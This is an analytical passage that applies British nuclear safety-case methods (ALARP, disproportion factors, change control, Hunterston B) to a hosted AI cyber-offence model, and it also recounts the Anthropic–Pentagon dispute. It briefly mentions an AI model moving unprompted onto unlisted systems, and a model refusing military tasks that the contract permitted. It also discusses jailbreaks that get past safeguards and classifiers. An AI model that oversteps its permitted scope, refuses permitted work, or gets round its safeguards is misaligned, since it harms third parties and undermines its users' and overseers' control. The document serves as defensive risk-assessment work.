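Here the bans and identity checks prevent 0.06 successes a year. A reviewer can trace this credit to the one week of extra work that the second red team measured, and can dispute that measurement. The method also accounts for the dependence between bans and classifiers. If new wording doesn't trigger the classifiers, the testers incur no bans and no penalty, so the credit for bans disappears.

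Clymer and colleagues do not include a written usage policy in their list of safeguards. Their model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it does not account for deterrence. A developer that wanted to count its policy as reducing risk would have to lower the model's value for a, the number of attempts, and would need the same evidence as before.

Clymer and colleagues account for attackers who adapt by continuing the red-team tests after release. The testers can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice might. If the developer predicts that risk will exceed its threshold, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated the appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets an answer to any forbidden question. With their example settings, risk took three months to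 pass the threshold, because novices needed time to use the answers.

Clymer and colleagues' method can support a claim that a measured amount of extra work keeps the risk from novices below a threshold. The red team should be more skilled than the novices, so the developer is more likely to underestimate the extra work than to overestimate it. But they call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also accept that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose conservative values.

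The method fits the hosted cyber model badly. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice must work for at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm, and they leave faster threats as an open problem. An attacker with a cyber model might need only a few successful requests and an afternoon, so a month to respond would be far too long. Some of the attackers in Anthropic's reports also weren't novices. Anthropic believed that the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had a state sponsor, and such a group could probably have put in many weeks of extra work.

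The time needed to get past a restriction is also irrelevant to several of the causes in the earlier table. A tester who misreads the scope of a job isn't trying to get past anything, and a thief with a working account has already passed the identity check. The developer could use this method for amateurs who lie about having permission, provided their attacks would take weeks. For actions the model takes unprompted, the developer would need to measure how often the software fails to block a command to an unlisted system.

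## Testing the ALARP argument with and without the restriction

The developer of the hosted cyber model could meet its target of 0.002 serious events a year only by claiming that its usage policy reduced the risk tenfold. The same claim makes every further safeguard look like worse value, because it leaves less risk for the safeguard to remove. A reviewer can find out how much a safety case depends on such a claim by working through the ALARP argument with and without it.

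### The procedure

1. List every assumption in the safety case about who uses the model and how.
2. Remove the assumptions that have no evidence behind them.
3. Recalculate the risk.
4. Return to each safeguard that the developer rejected as too expensive, and check whether its cost is still grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The list has to include assumptions that nobody wrote down as such. For the cyber model, it might begin like this.

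| Assumption | Evidence | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Customers test only systems they are authorised to test | A clause in the usage policy | Removes it |
| Account holders don't share or lose their passwords | A clause in the access terms | Removes it |
| Only paid accounts can reach the model | The server rejects everyone else, and staff test this regularly | Keeps it |
| The technical safeguards fail once in 100 attempts | Results from people paid to attack them | Keeps it, but also tries a higher figure in case someone publishes a jailbreak |
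| Staff switch the safeguards off only in a sealed test environment | An internal rule | Removes it until the developer has tested the seal |

To remove an assumption, the reviewer uses the frequency of misuse that the developer would expect if the clause did not exist, rather than treating every customer as a criminal.

### An identity-check scheme for the cyber model

Suppose each serious event causes £500 million of harm, and the developer is considering a scheme to verify the identity and employer of every tester. The scheme would cost £3 million a year and remove 80% of the remaining risk. If f is the number of serious events a year, H the harm from each and e the share of them that the scheme prevents, the yearly benefit is

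B = f × H × e

With no credit for the policy, f is 0.01 and the benefit is 0.01 × £500 million × 0.8, or £4 million a year. With tenfold credit, f is 0.001 and the benefit is £0.4 million a year. The last two columns apply disproportion factors (D) of 3 and 10.

| Credit for the policy | Benefit per year | Cost ÷ benefit | If D is 3 | If D is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £4 million | 0.75 | Must adopt | Must adopt |
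| It halves the risk | £2 million | 1.5 | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| It reduces the risk tenfold | £0.4 million | 7.5 | May refuse | Must adopt |

Without the credit, the scheme costs less than the harm it prevents, so the developer would have to adopt it even under an ordinary cost-benefit test. With the credit and a factor of 3, the developer may refuse. But the scheme would let the developer identify its customers and hold them to the policy. The developer therefore avoids paying for the measure that would enforce the policy by claiming that people already obey it.

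The scheme would also bring the model to its target even if the policy had no effect, since removing 80% of 0.01 serious events a year leaves 0.002. If the developer refuses the scheme and the policy has no effect, the model will produce five times the target number of serious events and ten times the number given in the safety case.

A reviewer can also work out how much credit the developer needs in order to refuse. Let k be the factor by which the developer claims the policy reduces risk, C the yearly cost of the scheme and B₀ its benefit with no credit for the policy. The developer may refuse only if

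k > D × B₀ ÷ C

Here B₀ ÷ C is 4 ÷ 3. At a disproportion factor of 3, the developer can refuse if it claims that the policy reduces risk more than fourfold. At a disproportion factor of 10, it would have to claim a more than thirteenfold reduction.

Reviewers should remove all the unsupported assumptions together. Suppose the developer claims that its policy, a tick-box, an annual reminder and a signed promise each halve the risk, for a combined factor of 16. The scheme then costs 12 times its benefit. If the reviewer removes only the claim for the signed promise, the scheme costs six times its benefit, so the developer can still refuse it at a factor of 3. Removing any other single claim gives the same result, so a reviewer who tested the claims one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

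### Checking the scheme's own numbers

The claim that the scheme removes 80% of the risk needs as much scrutiny as the claim for the policy. In the earlier fault analysis, customers who lied, customers who made honest mistakes and thieves with stolen accounts together caused 80% of serious events. The scheme would have to stop all of these events to remove that much risk, and identity checks are unlikely to prevent many honest mistakes.

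If the scheme prevented only half of all serious events, its benefit with no credit for the policy would be £2.5 million a year. It would then cost 1.2 times its benefit, so the developer would still have to adopt it at a factor of 2 or more. At a factor of 3, the developer would have to adopt it as long as it prevented at least 20% of serious events.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, written for inspectors, restricts what a company may count as a cost. The £3 million can include staff, training and continuing losses of business the scheme causes. It can't include the time customers spend finding their documents, because only the duty holder's own costs count. The developer also has to leave out the cost of any deluxe features and subtract any savings. If the scheme reduced payment fraud by £0.5 million a year, for example, its net cost would be £2.5 million.

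The benefits include preventing deaths, injuries and illness among workers and the public. ONR adds that it is usually appropriate to count clean-up and other social and economic harm when an accident affects people off the site. This matters for the cyber model because the £500 million would probably be mostly disruption. If it consisted only of deaths, it would represent about 370 of them at the value in HSE's checklist, which was about £1.3 million per death in 2003.

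### Choosing the disproportion factor

British regulators' rules of thumb for this factor come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. According to ONR, John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and about 10 for higher ones.

The people harmed by an attack on a hospital are members of the public, so the developer would choose a factor between about 2 and about 10. In an example from HSE's checklist, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year. Eliminating the risk over the plant's remaining 25 years would be worth £9,283. Because the consequences are so severe, HSE multiplies this by 10 and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would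 have to justify it.

On this reasoning, a reviewer of the cyber model should start at 10 and let the developer argue for a lower number. At 10, the developer would have to adopt the identity checks even with tenfold credit for its policy.

The developer can benefit from the same credit again through the choice of factor. Regulators expect the factor to rise with the risk, and the credit makes the risk look lower. A developer could therefore use the policy first to cut the benefit from £4 million to £0.4 million, and then to argue for a factor of 2 instead of 10. The most it would have to spend on the scheme would fall from £40 million a year to £0.8 million, a fiftyfold reduction based on a claim that the policy reduces the risk tenfold. A reviewer should choose the factor using the risk calculated without the unsupported credit.

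HSE's checklist also accounts for inputs that may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used the most cautious value, HSE doesn't find its case against a measure compelling if the cost exceeds the allowed multiple of the benefit by less than that factor. In the example, the cost is 7.5 times the benefit and the allowed multiple is 3, so the cost exceeds the limit by a factor of only 2.5. Even a reviewer who accepted the tenfold credit for the policy could therefore reject the developer's refusal. If the policy's effect might be anything from nothing to tenfold, the uncertainty is a factor of ten, and the cost would have to be more than 30 times the benefit for the refusal to be compelling.

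A developer could object that giving the policy no credit is also a guess, and that a fair analysis would average the possibilities. Suppose it believes that there is a probability p that the policy reduces risk tenfold, and that otherwise the policy does nothing. The expected benefit of the identity checks, in millions of pounds a year, is then

4 − 3.6 × p

At a factor of 3, the developer may refuse only if this is below £1 million, so it must be more than 83% sure that the policy works tenfold. That much confidence would be hard to justify for a policy nobody has tested. At a factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt the scheme even if it were certain that the policy works tenfold.

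If Britain replaced gross disproportion with plain proportionality and the factor fell to 1, a policy that prevented just over a quarter of serious events would be enough to excuse the developer from the scheme. Claims that the policy has a small effect would then need much better evidence than they do now.

### Relevant good practice

The arithmetic matters less where there is relevant good practice, ONR's term for controls that would typically reduce risk to ALARP in similar circumstances. These controls may be equipment, procedures, training or methods of analysis. A practice is "good" if it satisfies the law, even if better practice exists elsewhere, and "relevant" if it fits the particular risk.

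ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice come first, followed by regulators' published guidance and then other written sources, such as standards and industry guidance. Well-established but unwritten industry practice comes last.

To count as good practice, a measure must be good enough to reduce the risk to ALARP. Most AI developers publish a usage policy, but that doesn't show that publishing one meets this test. The vetting that Anthropic and OpenAI apply before giving customers access to their least restricted cyber models is a stronger candidate, but it is still recent and no regulator has recognised it as sufficient.

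If a regulator recognised vetting as good practice for cyber models, the developer in the example couldn't refuse it just because it cost 7.5 times its benefit. Both regulators don't let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice unless the company's alternative is at least as effective. ONR also expects good practice to change with knowledge and technology, so a developer that had properly refused a measure one year might have to adopt it the next.

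HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* warns that a company may need measures beyond good practice if one event could harm large numbers of people and the existing practice doesn't fully cover the circumstances. This applies to a frontier model, so its developer would usually have to make a fuller argument than compliance with good practice.

### After the model meets its target

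The developer still has work to do when it reaches the target of 0.002 events a year. ONR expects a safety case to establish operating limits and also to keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable. At the target, the cyber model would still cause an average of £1 million of harm a year. A measure that halved this would be worth £0.5 million a year, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £5 million a year on it.

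ONR doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as a defence of an intolerable risk. It also treats tolerability and ALARP as separate questions, so a company could do everything reasonably practicable and still run an unacceptable risk. HSE goes further in its guidance for major-hazard chemical sites and says that a company can't demonstrate ALARP for an intolerable risk.

In the example, 0.002 is only the developer's own target. If a regulator made it the limit of tolerability, a developer without evidence for its policy would exceed it, at 0.01, and would have to reduce the risk or stop offering the model, whatever the cost.

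### Bounding use with a monitored restriction

The calculations so far include little credit for the usage policy, but a restriction on use can support an ALARP argument if the developer monitors it and controls access. Car makers already do something similar when they define an operational design domain for an automated driving system, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work properly. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea to AI in general. She notes that a system that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

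Khlaaf would have assessors define the domain under five headings:

- the application, such as healthcare or finance
- the people involved, including those whom the system affects
- the parts of the system through which harm could arise, such as its data or interfaces
- protected characteristics, such as age and disability
- the organisation's assets

The assessors then examine combinations of these and record the hazards. A general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each intended use.

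For the cyber model, the domain might be security testing by named staff of verified firms, using tools the developer hosts, on systems in a verified list. This gives the analysts something definite to study, but the developer still has to keep the model inside the domain with software that blocks commands to unlisted systems, and check that the software works.

Trail of Bits (2023), the security company that published Khlaaf's paper, advised the US government on AI accountability and said that auditors need verifiable claims about what a system is supposed to do. "The model acts only on listed systems" is such a claim if the developer hosts the tools, but "Customers use the model lawfully" is not.

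If tests showed that the list and the software block reduce serious events from 0.01 to 0.001 a year, the identity checks would cost 7.5 times their benefit, the same ratio as when the developer claimed tenfold credit for its policy. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer could use this evidence, though not the clause alone, to justify refusing the checks, provided that the measurements were precise enough to meet HSE's point about uncertainty.

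This argument fails for customers who run the model's commands on their own computers, because the developer can't check the target. The developer would have to either exclude these customers from the domain and stop them from using the model in this way, or calculate their risk separately without the credit.

### Partial credit for the terms

It is also reasonable to give terms some credit even without strong access controls, since giving them none would probably understate their effect. They give the developer a contractual right to ban customers, could help it in court, and show honest customers what they may not do.

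It is hard to decide how much the terms add, because a measurement of how well the developer bans accounts already includes their contribution, and no developer has yet shown how much misuse its lawsuits deter. The effect on honest customers is easier to defend. In the fault analysis, honest mistakes caused 10% of serious events. If a clear clause prevented nine out of ten of these, it would reduce the total by 9%. The benefit of the identity checks would then fall from £4 million to £3.64 million a year, and the developer would still have to adopt the checks.

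Even the generous credit in the fault analysis, which also halved the events caused by dishonest customers, reduced the total only from 1 to 0.66. If the scheme still removed 80% of the remainder, its benefit would be £2.64 million a year and its cost about 1.1 times that. The developer and a sceptical reviewer could disagree about the size of the credit and still agree that the developer should adopt the scheme.

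Partial credit matters more when a decision is close. Suppose a different measure had the same effect as the scheme but cost £10 million a year. Without credit for the terms, it would cost 2.5 times its benefit, so at a factor of 3 the developer would have to adopt it. With the generous credit, it would cost 3.8 times its benefit, and the developer could refuse. To justify refusing, the developer would need evidence of a reduction much smaller than tenfold.

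A developer that claims its terms reduce risk tenfold is treating them as equal to a graded safety system. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces the scale engineers use to grade the performance of such systems. The lowest of the four grades requires a system to reduce risk by a factor of at least 10, and the highest requires a factor of at least 10,000.

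### Assessing what the model can do

The strictest view is that a developer should ignore its list of permitted uses and assess a general-purpose model on what it can do, because nobody can limit the uses of a tool that works for almost anything. Many developers' safety frameworks already use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now because they think developers can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause. Their reason is not that use is impossible to limit. They would still have companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that decision to help set the capability thresholds.

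Khlaaf accepts part of the argument for assessing capability. She thinks nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model without a defined operating envelope, because it has too many possible uses. But she concludes that developers must define the uses. She notes that aviation regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements, and that there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle.

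Khlaaf and Myers West are more critical of capability tests. They argue that safety depends on context, and that developers have wrongly used general tests of ability in place of evidence that a system is safe in a particular role. They are mainly concerned with military systems and critical infrastructure, where a model may fail at the job it was given. They accept that capability tests can be useful if assessors apply systematic safety thinking to them.

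These arguments partly concern different dangers. If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to see first, assessors have to study that hospital, its patients and the mistakes the model makes there. They would learn very little about that risk by testing whether the model can write malware. Such a test is relevant if a criminal might use the model to attack the hospital, but the list of intended uses is then of little help, because the criminal won't keep to it. A developer therefore needs to assess how the model could fail in its intended uses, and how anyone who can reach it could misuse its capabilities.

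The main objection to assessing capability alone is that it would forbid useful systems. The cyber model would fail such an assessment because it can break into computers, but security teams need this ability to find weaknesses before attackers do. Koessler and colleagues warn that capability thresholds can be too restrictive if developers ignore the likelihood of harm, which may be low, for example, when malicious people can't access the model.

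Restricting access answers much of this objection because it changes who can use the capability. Suppose, as an invented example, that the developer closes the cyber model to everyone except 200 vetted firms, which do a tenth of the previous testing. Most causes of serious events fall in proportion to use. The number of customers who lie falls further because vetting rejects most of them, while the developer's own tests stay the same.

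| Cause | Events per year without technical safeguards: any paid account | 200 vetted firms |
|---|---|---|
| A customer lies about having permission | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| An honest customer mistakes the boundary | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A thief uses a tester's account | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| The model moves unprompted to another system | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| The developer's staff test the model and it reaches an outside system | 0.05 | 0.05 |
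| Total | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If the technical safeguards still fail once in 100 attempts, we would expect 0.001 serious events a year, which is within the target. The model is as capable as before, and the reviewer has assumed nothing about the usage policy. The reduction comes from a server that rejects unapproved users and a vetting process that the developer can test with fake applicants.

The developer would lose much of this reduction if it gave the vetted firms a version without safeguards. The four causes that involve customers would then produce 0.05 events a year, 25 times the target. The developer would at least have to keep blocking commands to unlisted systems. Tests that staff run with the safeguards off would still need their own barrier.

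Closing the model to most customers isn't always reasonably practicable either. ONR expects companies to start with the safest option and justify choosing a less safe one. Suppose vetted-only access would cost the developer £20 million a year in lost profit, £17 million more than the identity checks. It would prevent 0.001 more events a year than the checks, a benefit worth £0.5 million. The extra cost is 34 times the extra benefit, so the developer could adopt the identity checks instead, even if it had to accept any safer option costing up to 10 times its benefit.

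Developers of open-weight models can't use this reply, because they can't restrict access. Of the three approaches, only assessment by capability still works for them against deliberate misuse. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argues that finding a nuclear policy unsuited to AI is a useful lesson. Operating limits on use are a good example, since nobody can keep the use of an open-weight model within them.

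### When the harm is catastrophic or hard to estimate

All of these calculations assume that an event causes £500 million of harm on average, and a reviewer should ask how the result changes if that figure is wrong. With tenfold credit for the policy and a factor of 3, the developer can refuse the identity checks only while the average harm is below £1.25 billion. Above that, it must adopt them even if the policy works as well as the developer claims.

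A rare catastrophe could easily push the average past this point. Suppose one serious event in 1,000 spread to hospitals and power stations across the country and caused £1 trillion of harm. The average harm would rise to about £1.5 billion, and two-thirds of it would come from a kind of event that nobody had ever observed. If analysts instead put the frequency at one event in 10,000, the average would be about £600 million and the developer could refuse again. Data on ordinary break-ins could not show which frequency was right.

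The calculation fails if the harm has no upper limit. If analysts gave human extinction an infinite value, any safeguard that made it slightly less likely would have an infinite benefit. The developer could never refuse such safeguards, including switching the model off, and the calculation would not help it choose among them.

Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates highly unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers don't fully understand how the models work or why they fail. Khlaaf adds that the methods engineers use for random equipment failures don't suit AI models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She leaves estimating likelihood to future research.

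Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could also exploit the unreliability of these numbers to produce the low estimates they want. They suggest involving outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps towards the harm. For the cyber model, one person might estimate how often customers lie, another how often the safeguards fail and a third how much harm follows. None of them would need to know how much the identity checks cost.

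Comparing the argument with and without the policy is useful even when nobody can agree on how large the harm would be. Crediting the policy with a tenfold reduction in risk makes any other safeguard look ten times worse value, whether an event costs £500 million or £500 billion. A reviewer can therefore identify the credit as unsupported, and measure its effect on the comparison, without knowing the true risk.

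The reviewer can't use the final ratio to decide whether an extremely expensive safeguard against a catastrophe is worth having, so the developer would have to explain in words why it shouldn't take the safer option. It could rely on the policy in that explanation only if it had evidence that people complied.

Somebody also has to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that society should decide how much to accept. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. In the cyber example, the developer chose the target, the value of the harm, the disproportion factor and the credit for its own policy, and would save £3 million a year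 if the result favoured it.

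## Changing a limit without invalidating the safety case

A safety case covers a plant or a model as it was when analysts studied it, but plants and models change. A reactor's core ages, and a developer adds tools to a model or opens it to new customers. Sometimes the company wants a different limit because the old one has become expensive to keep. Engineers use change control, a procedure that requires someone to check the safety case before a change takes effect.

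### How a British plant changes a rule

ONR expects licensees that change an operating rule to write a safety case for the new rule and review it as thoroughly as they would review a modification to the equipment.

Suppose a job in the glovebox would go faster with two canisters inside. Analysts have shown that four are safe, but raising the limit from one to two still reduces the margin. A worker who brings in one canister too many now brings in a third, so engineers have to change the measures that stopped a third canister to stop a fourth. If those measures fail, the box will hold four canisters instead of the three it would have held under the old limit, leaving no margin.

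ONR can require a licensee to submit particular rules for approval. Licence Condition 23(5) then forbids the licensee to alter an approved rule without ONR's approval. The licensee can change its other rules through its own procedures.

Under Condition 23(6), ONR may agree to suspend an approved rule temporarily if circumstances make this necessary. In its request, the licensee must justify the suspension on safety grounds, state how long it will last and describe the temporary procedures. The request must first pass the licensee's own approval process.

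A licensee may need a temporary rule at short notice, for example until it can repair a pump. ONR accepts this if the rule stays within the safety case and someone makes sure it ends. Its inspectors look for long-standing "temporary" rules, because a licensee could use them to avoid full change control.

The developer of the hosted cyber model could face a similar request. Suppose a hospital under attack asks the developer to let its security firm follow the intruder onto systems outside the verified list for 48 hours. The developer might reasonably agree if an employee approves each new target and the software block comes back on automatically. If the exemption is still in place six months later, the safety case relies on a barrier that no longer applies to this customer.

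### The cracked bricks at Hunterston B

Hunterston B, a power station on Scotland's west coast, had two gas-cooled reactors, numbered 3 and 4. *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), a report by the regulator, ONR, on restarting Reactor 3, describes the change of limit in detail. Each core contained about 3,000 graphite bricks, stacked to form channels for the fuel and control rods. Radiation makes the bricks shrink and crack late in a reactor's life. Too many cracks could distort the channels, and in an earthquake the control rods might then fail to enter the core and shut the reactor down.

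The operator, EDF Energy, had two limits in its safety case for Reactor 3. The damage tolerance level was 700 cracked bricks, the most that analysts had shown to be safe. The operational allowance was 350, and EDF intended to stay below it. Of those 350, no more than 180 could have two cracks, and no more than 20 could have a single crack open by more than 18 millimetres.

The reactor shut down on 9 March 2018 with an estimated 377 cracks, according to The Ferret's *Cracks in Hunterston nuclear reactor predicted to rise to 1,000*. Inspectors can't look at every brick, so EDF estimates the total with a statistical model based on the channels it inspects. If the estimate was right, the reactor must have passed 350 cracks while still running, without anyone knowing. EDF's earlier predictions had been too low because they left out cracks that a cracked brick can cause in its neighbours.

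In *Hunterston B Reactor 3* (2018), the regulator, ONR, welcomed EDF's decision to keep the reactor off while the company reconsidered the longer-term safety case. The BBC's *Over 350 cracks found in Hunterston B nuclear reactor* quotes an ONR spokesperson as saying that the reactor had exceeded its operational limit but that there was a significant margin beyond it. EDF Energy likewise called 350 cracks a prudent assumption, not the limit of safe operation.

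The limits changed first at Reactor 4, which had fewer cracks. On 20 August 2019 ONR let it restart and run for about four months. ONR warned in *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019) that the core's longer-term condition remained uncertain and that EDF would have to justify any further operation. Slides on the document-sharing site Sambuz (2019), which appear to be ONR's, list the old and new limits. ONR agreed to the Reactor 3 case on 27 August 2020.

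| Safety case | Operational allowance | Damage tolerance level | Cracked bricks predicted by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor 3, until March 2018 | 350 | 700 | Fewer than 350 |
| Reactor 4, August 2019 | 700 | 1,331 | 467 |
| Reactor 3, August 2020 | None | 1,331 | 781 |

Reactor 3 had been off for almost two and a half years when ONR gave EDF permission to run it for about six months. After that, EDF had to inspect the core again and write another safety case. ONR gave the permission under Licence Condition 22, which covers modifications, rather than Condition 23(5). The practical effect was much the same, since EDF could not restart the reactor on its own authority.

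The total number of cracks is a crude measure. ONR's graphite specialist noted that a brick with one crack open by up to 6 millimetres behaves much like an intact brick. The more damaging types of cracking were further from their limits. EDF predicted that 49 bricks would have two or more cracks after six months, against a tolerance level of 300.

### Raising the limit after passing it

Critics thought EDF and ONR had changed the rule to suit the reactor. Ian Fairlie of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament accused ONR of "continuously moving the safety goalposts", The Ferret reported. Ross Greer, a Green member of the Scottish Parliament, objected to power stations rewriting their safety rules whenever their reactors exceeded limits the stations had set themselves.

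ONR replied that EDF had always intended to raise the tolerance level, that ONR had understood this, and that better methods of analysis had made the increase possible. The Herald had earlier reported that EDF was asking to raise the permitted share of cracked bricks from 10% to 20%, which supports the claim about EDF's intentions. EDF said its critics didn't understand how safety cases develop as new evidence comes in.

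The critics have a point about the operational allowance, which EDF exceeded, doubled for the other reactor and then dropped for Reactor 3. ONR's specialist didn't think dropping it weakened the argument, because EDF had chosen the old figure arbitrarily and still had to show a substantial margin below the tolerance level. By this measure the margin had shrunk slightly, since the old allowance was 50% of the old tolerance level and the predicted 781 cracks were 59% of the new level.

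One sign that a company has revised its analysis honestly is that some of the new results went against it, as some of EDF's did. Its engineers found that an earthquake would rock the core as well as shake it sideways, which their model had not properly captured. They also found that the keys joining the ends of the bricks could be up to 45% weaker than they had assumed. ONR then pressed EDF on whether an earthquake could itself crack more bricks. EDF estimated that an earthquake expected once in 10,000 years could add up to 100 bricks with two or more cracks. That would raise the total from 49 to about 150, which is half the tolerance level.

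ONR's specialist also had reservations. Unlike earlier cases, this one demonstrated no margin beyond the tolerance level, and the specialist thought EDF's method was approaching the limit of what it could justify. ONR recommended that EDF quantify the main uncertainties before asking to go further. World Nuclear News' *Hunterston B cleared for six months of operation* reports that ONR later allowed both reactors another six months of operation. EDF had already said it would close Reactor 3 by 7 January 2022, and both reactors had shut for good by that date.

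Whether or not ONR was too lenient, EDF had to keep the reactor shut down until it had a new safety argument, and people who did not profit from the electricity examined that argument. ONR also published its reasons, which is how the critics learned about the specialist's reservations.

### Terms that a developer can change alone

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses. The company then published a shorter version without those words. The new version still banned using OpenAI's services to harm people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept reported the change two days later.

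OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cyber security tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. These are reasonable motives for an edit, and the old wording was too broad to be a good operating rule.

But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any analysis of what military customers might do with its models, or of what would happen if a model made a mistake in their work. If a safety case had assumed that no armed force would use the model, that assumption would have lost its only support that day, and no one would have had to revise the case first.

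### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US defence department tried to make Anthropic change its terms. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Anthropic says the department had been using its model Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. A safety case for this customer that cited only the public usage policy would therefore have cited the wrong document.

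In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic later told the court it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions.

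The talks failed, and on 4 March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in two notices under different laws. The government normally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation prevents defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic challenged the notices in separate courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of them and found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other by two votes to one.

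ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority noted Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract. They did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

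Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the surviving designation remains in force for defence work but does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

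The two sides describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, as saying on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His description is much broader than the two restrictions Anthropic says it kept. An operating rule that the operator and its main user described so differently would fail ONR's test of clear wording.

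The department had its own safety argument, that a model could endanger soldiers by unexpectedly refusing a task during an operation. Protective equipment in plants can similarly start when nothing is wrong, and ONR wants enough margin between normal operation and the trip setting to prevent this. For a military user, the equivalent would be a published list of what the model refuses, which the customer could test before relying on the model.

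Anthropic kept two restrictions under heavy commercial pressure, as a plant operator should if its safety case depends on them. But it also says it was willing to drop the others, and a reviewer would want to know what analysis supported that. If those restrictions had been operating limits, the company would have needed a revised safety case for each use it was about to allow. If it could drop them without one, the safety case probably hadn't depended on them much.

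The courts considered whether the department had the authority to exclude Anthropic and whether it had done so in retaliation. They didn't have to decide whether Claude was safe enough for any particular military use, and neither side had to justify its position on this to an independent body. At Hunterston, ONR had to decide whether the plant was safe enough to operate.

### When the model changes and the terms do not

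A policy can also become out of date without anyone changing it. Suppose the cyber model's usage policy has forbidden unauthorised testing in the same words for two years, while the developer has replaced the model three times, connected it to new tools and let it work overnight without supervision. The safety case would then be based on an analysis of a weaker system.

In the earlier example, a version open only to 200 vetted firms would cause 0.001 serious events a year, half the target of 0.002. A new version that doubled the frequency of serious events would use up the safety case's margin. One that quadrupled it would cause 0.004 a year, twice the target, even if the developer had the same customers and they behaved no worse.

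A new tool may affect only one of the five causes. Before any technical safeguards, the analysts expected 0.015 events a year from the model moving unprompted to another system. Suppose overnight working increases unsupervised actions twentyfold and these events rise in proportion, to 0.3 a year. The total from all five causes then rises from 0.10 to 0.385 a year. With safeguards that fail once in 100 attempts, this leaves about 0.0039 serious events a year, nearly twice the target.

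Old ALARP decisions can become wrong for the same reason. In the earlier calculation, the developer was allowed to choose identity checks over restricting the model to vetted firms, because the restriction would have cost 34 times the extra benefit. If serious events become four times as frequent under both options and the costs stay the same, the extra benefit rises from £0.5 million to £2 million a year. The ratio of cost to benefit falls to 8.5, so with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would now have to restrict the model to vetted firms.

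EDF's restart permission at Hunterston limited this kind of drift because it expired after about six months. The reactor then had to stop, whether or not EDF had noticed that the core had aged too much. The developer of a cyber model could similarly set its safety case to expire after six months unless somebody renews it.

### Changes that should trigger a review

The safety case needs a list of changes that reopen it as well as an expiry date, because the developer might release a much stronger model in the second month. For the hosted cyber model, the list might look like this.

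| Change | What the reviewers should check again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or further training of the current one | How often an intrusion becomes a serious event, and how often the safeguards fail |
| A new tool, or longer work without supervision | How often the model moves unprompted to another system |
| Tools that run on customers' own computers | Whether the developer can still see and block each target |
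| A new setting for the classifier | How many dangerous requests get through before and after |
| A new group of customers, or less strict vetting | How many customers lie, and how many lose control of their accounts |
| New wording in the usage policy or a customer's contract | Every assumption in the safety case that cites the old wording |
| Fewer staff to review alerts | How long a breach goes undetected |
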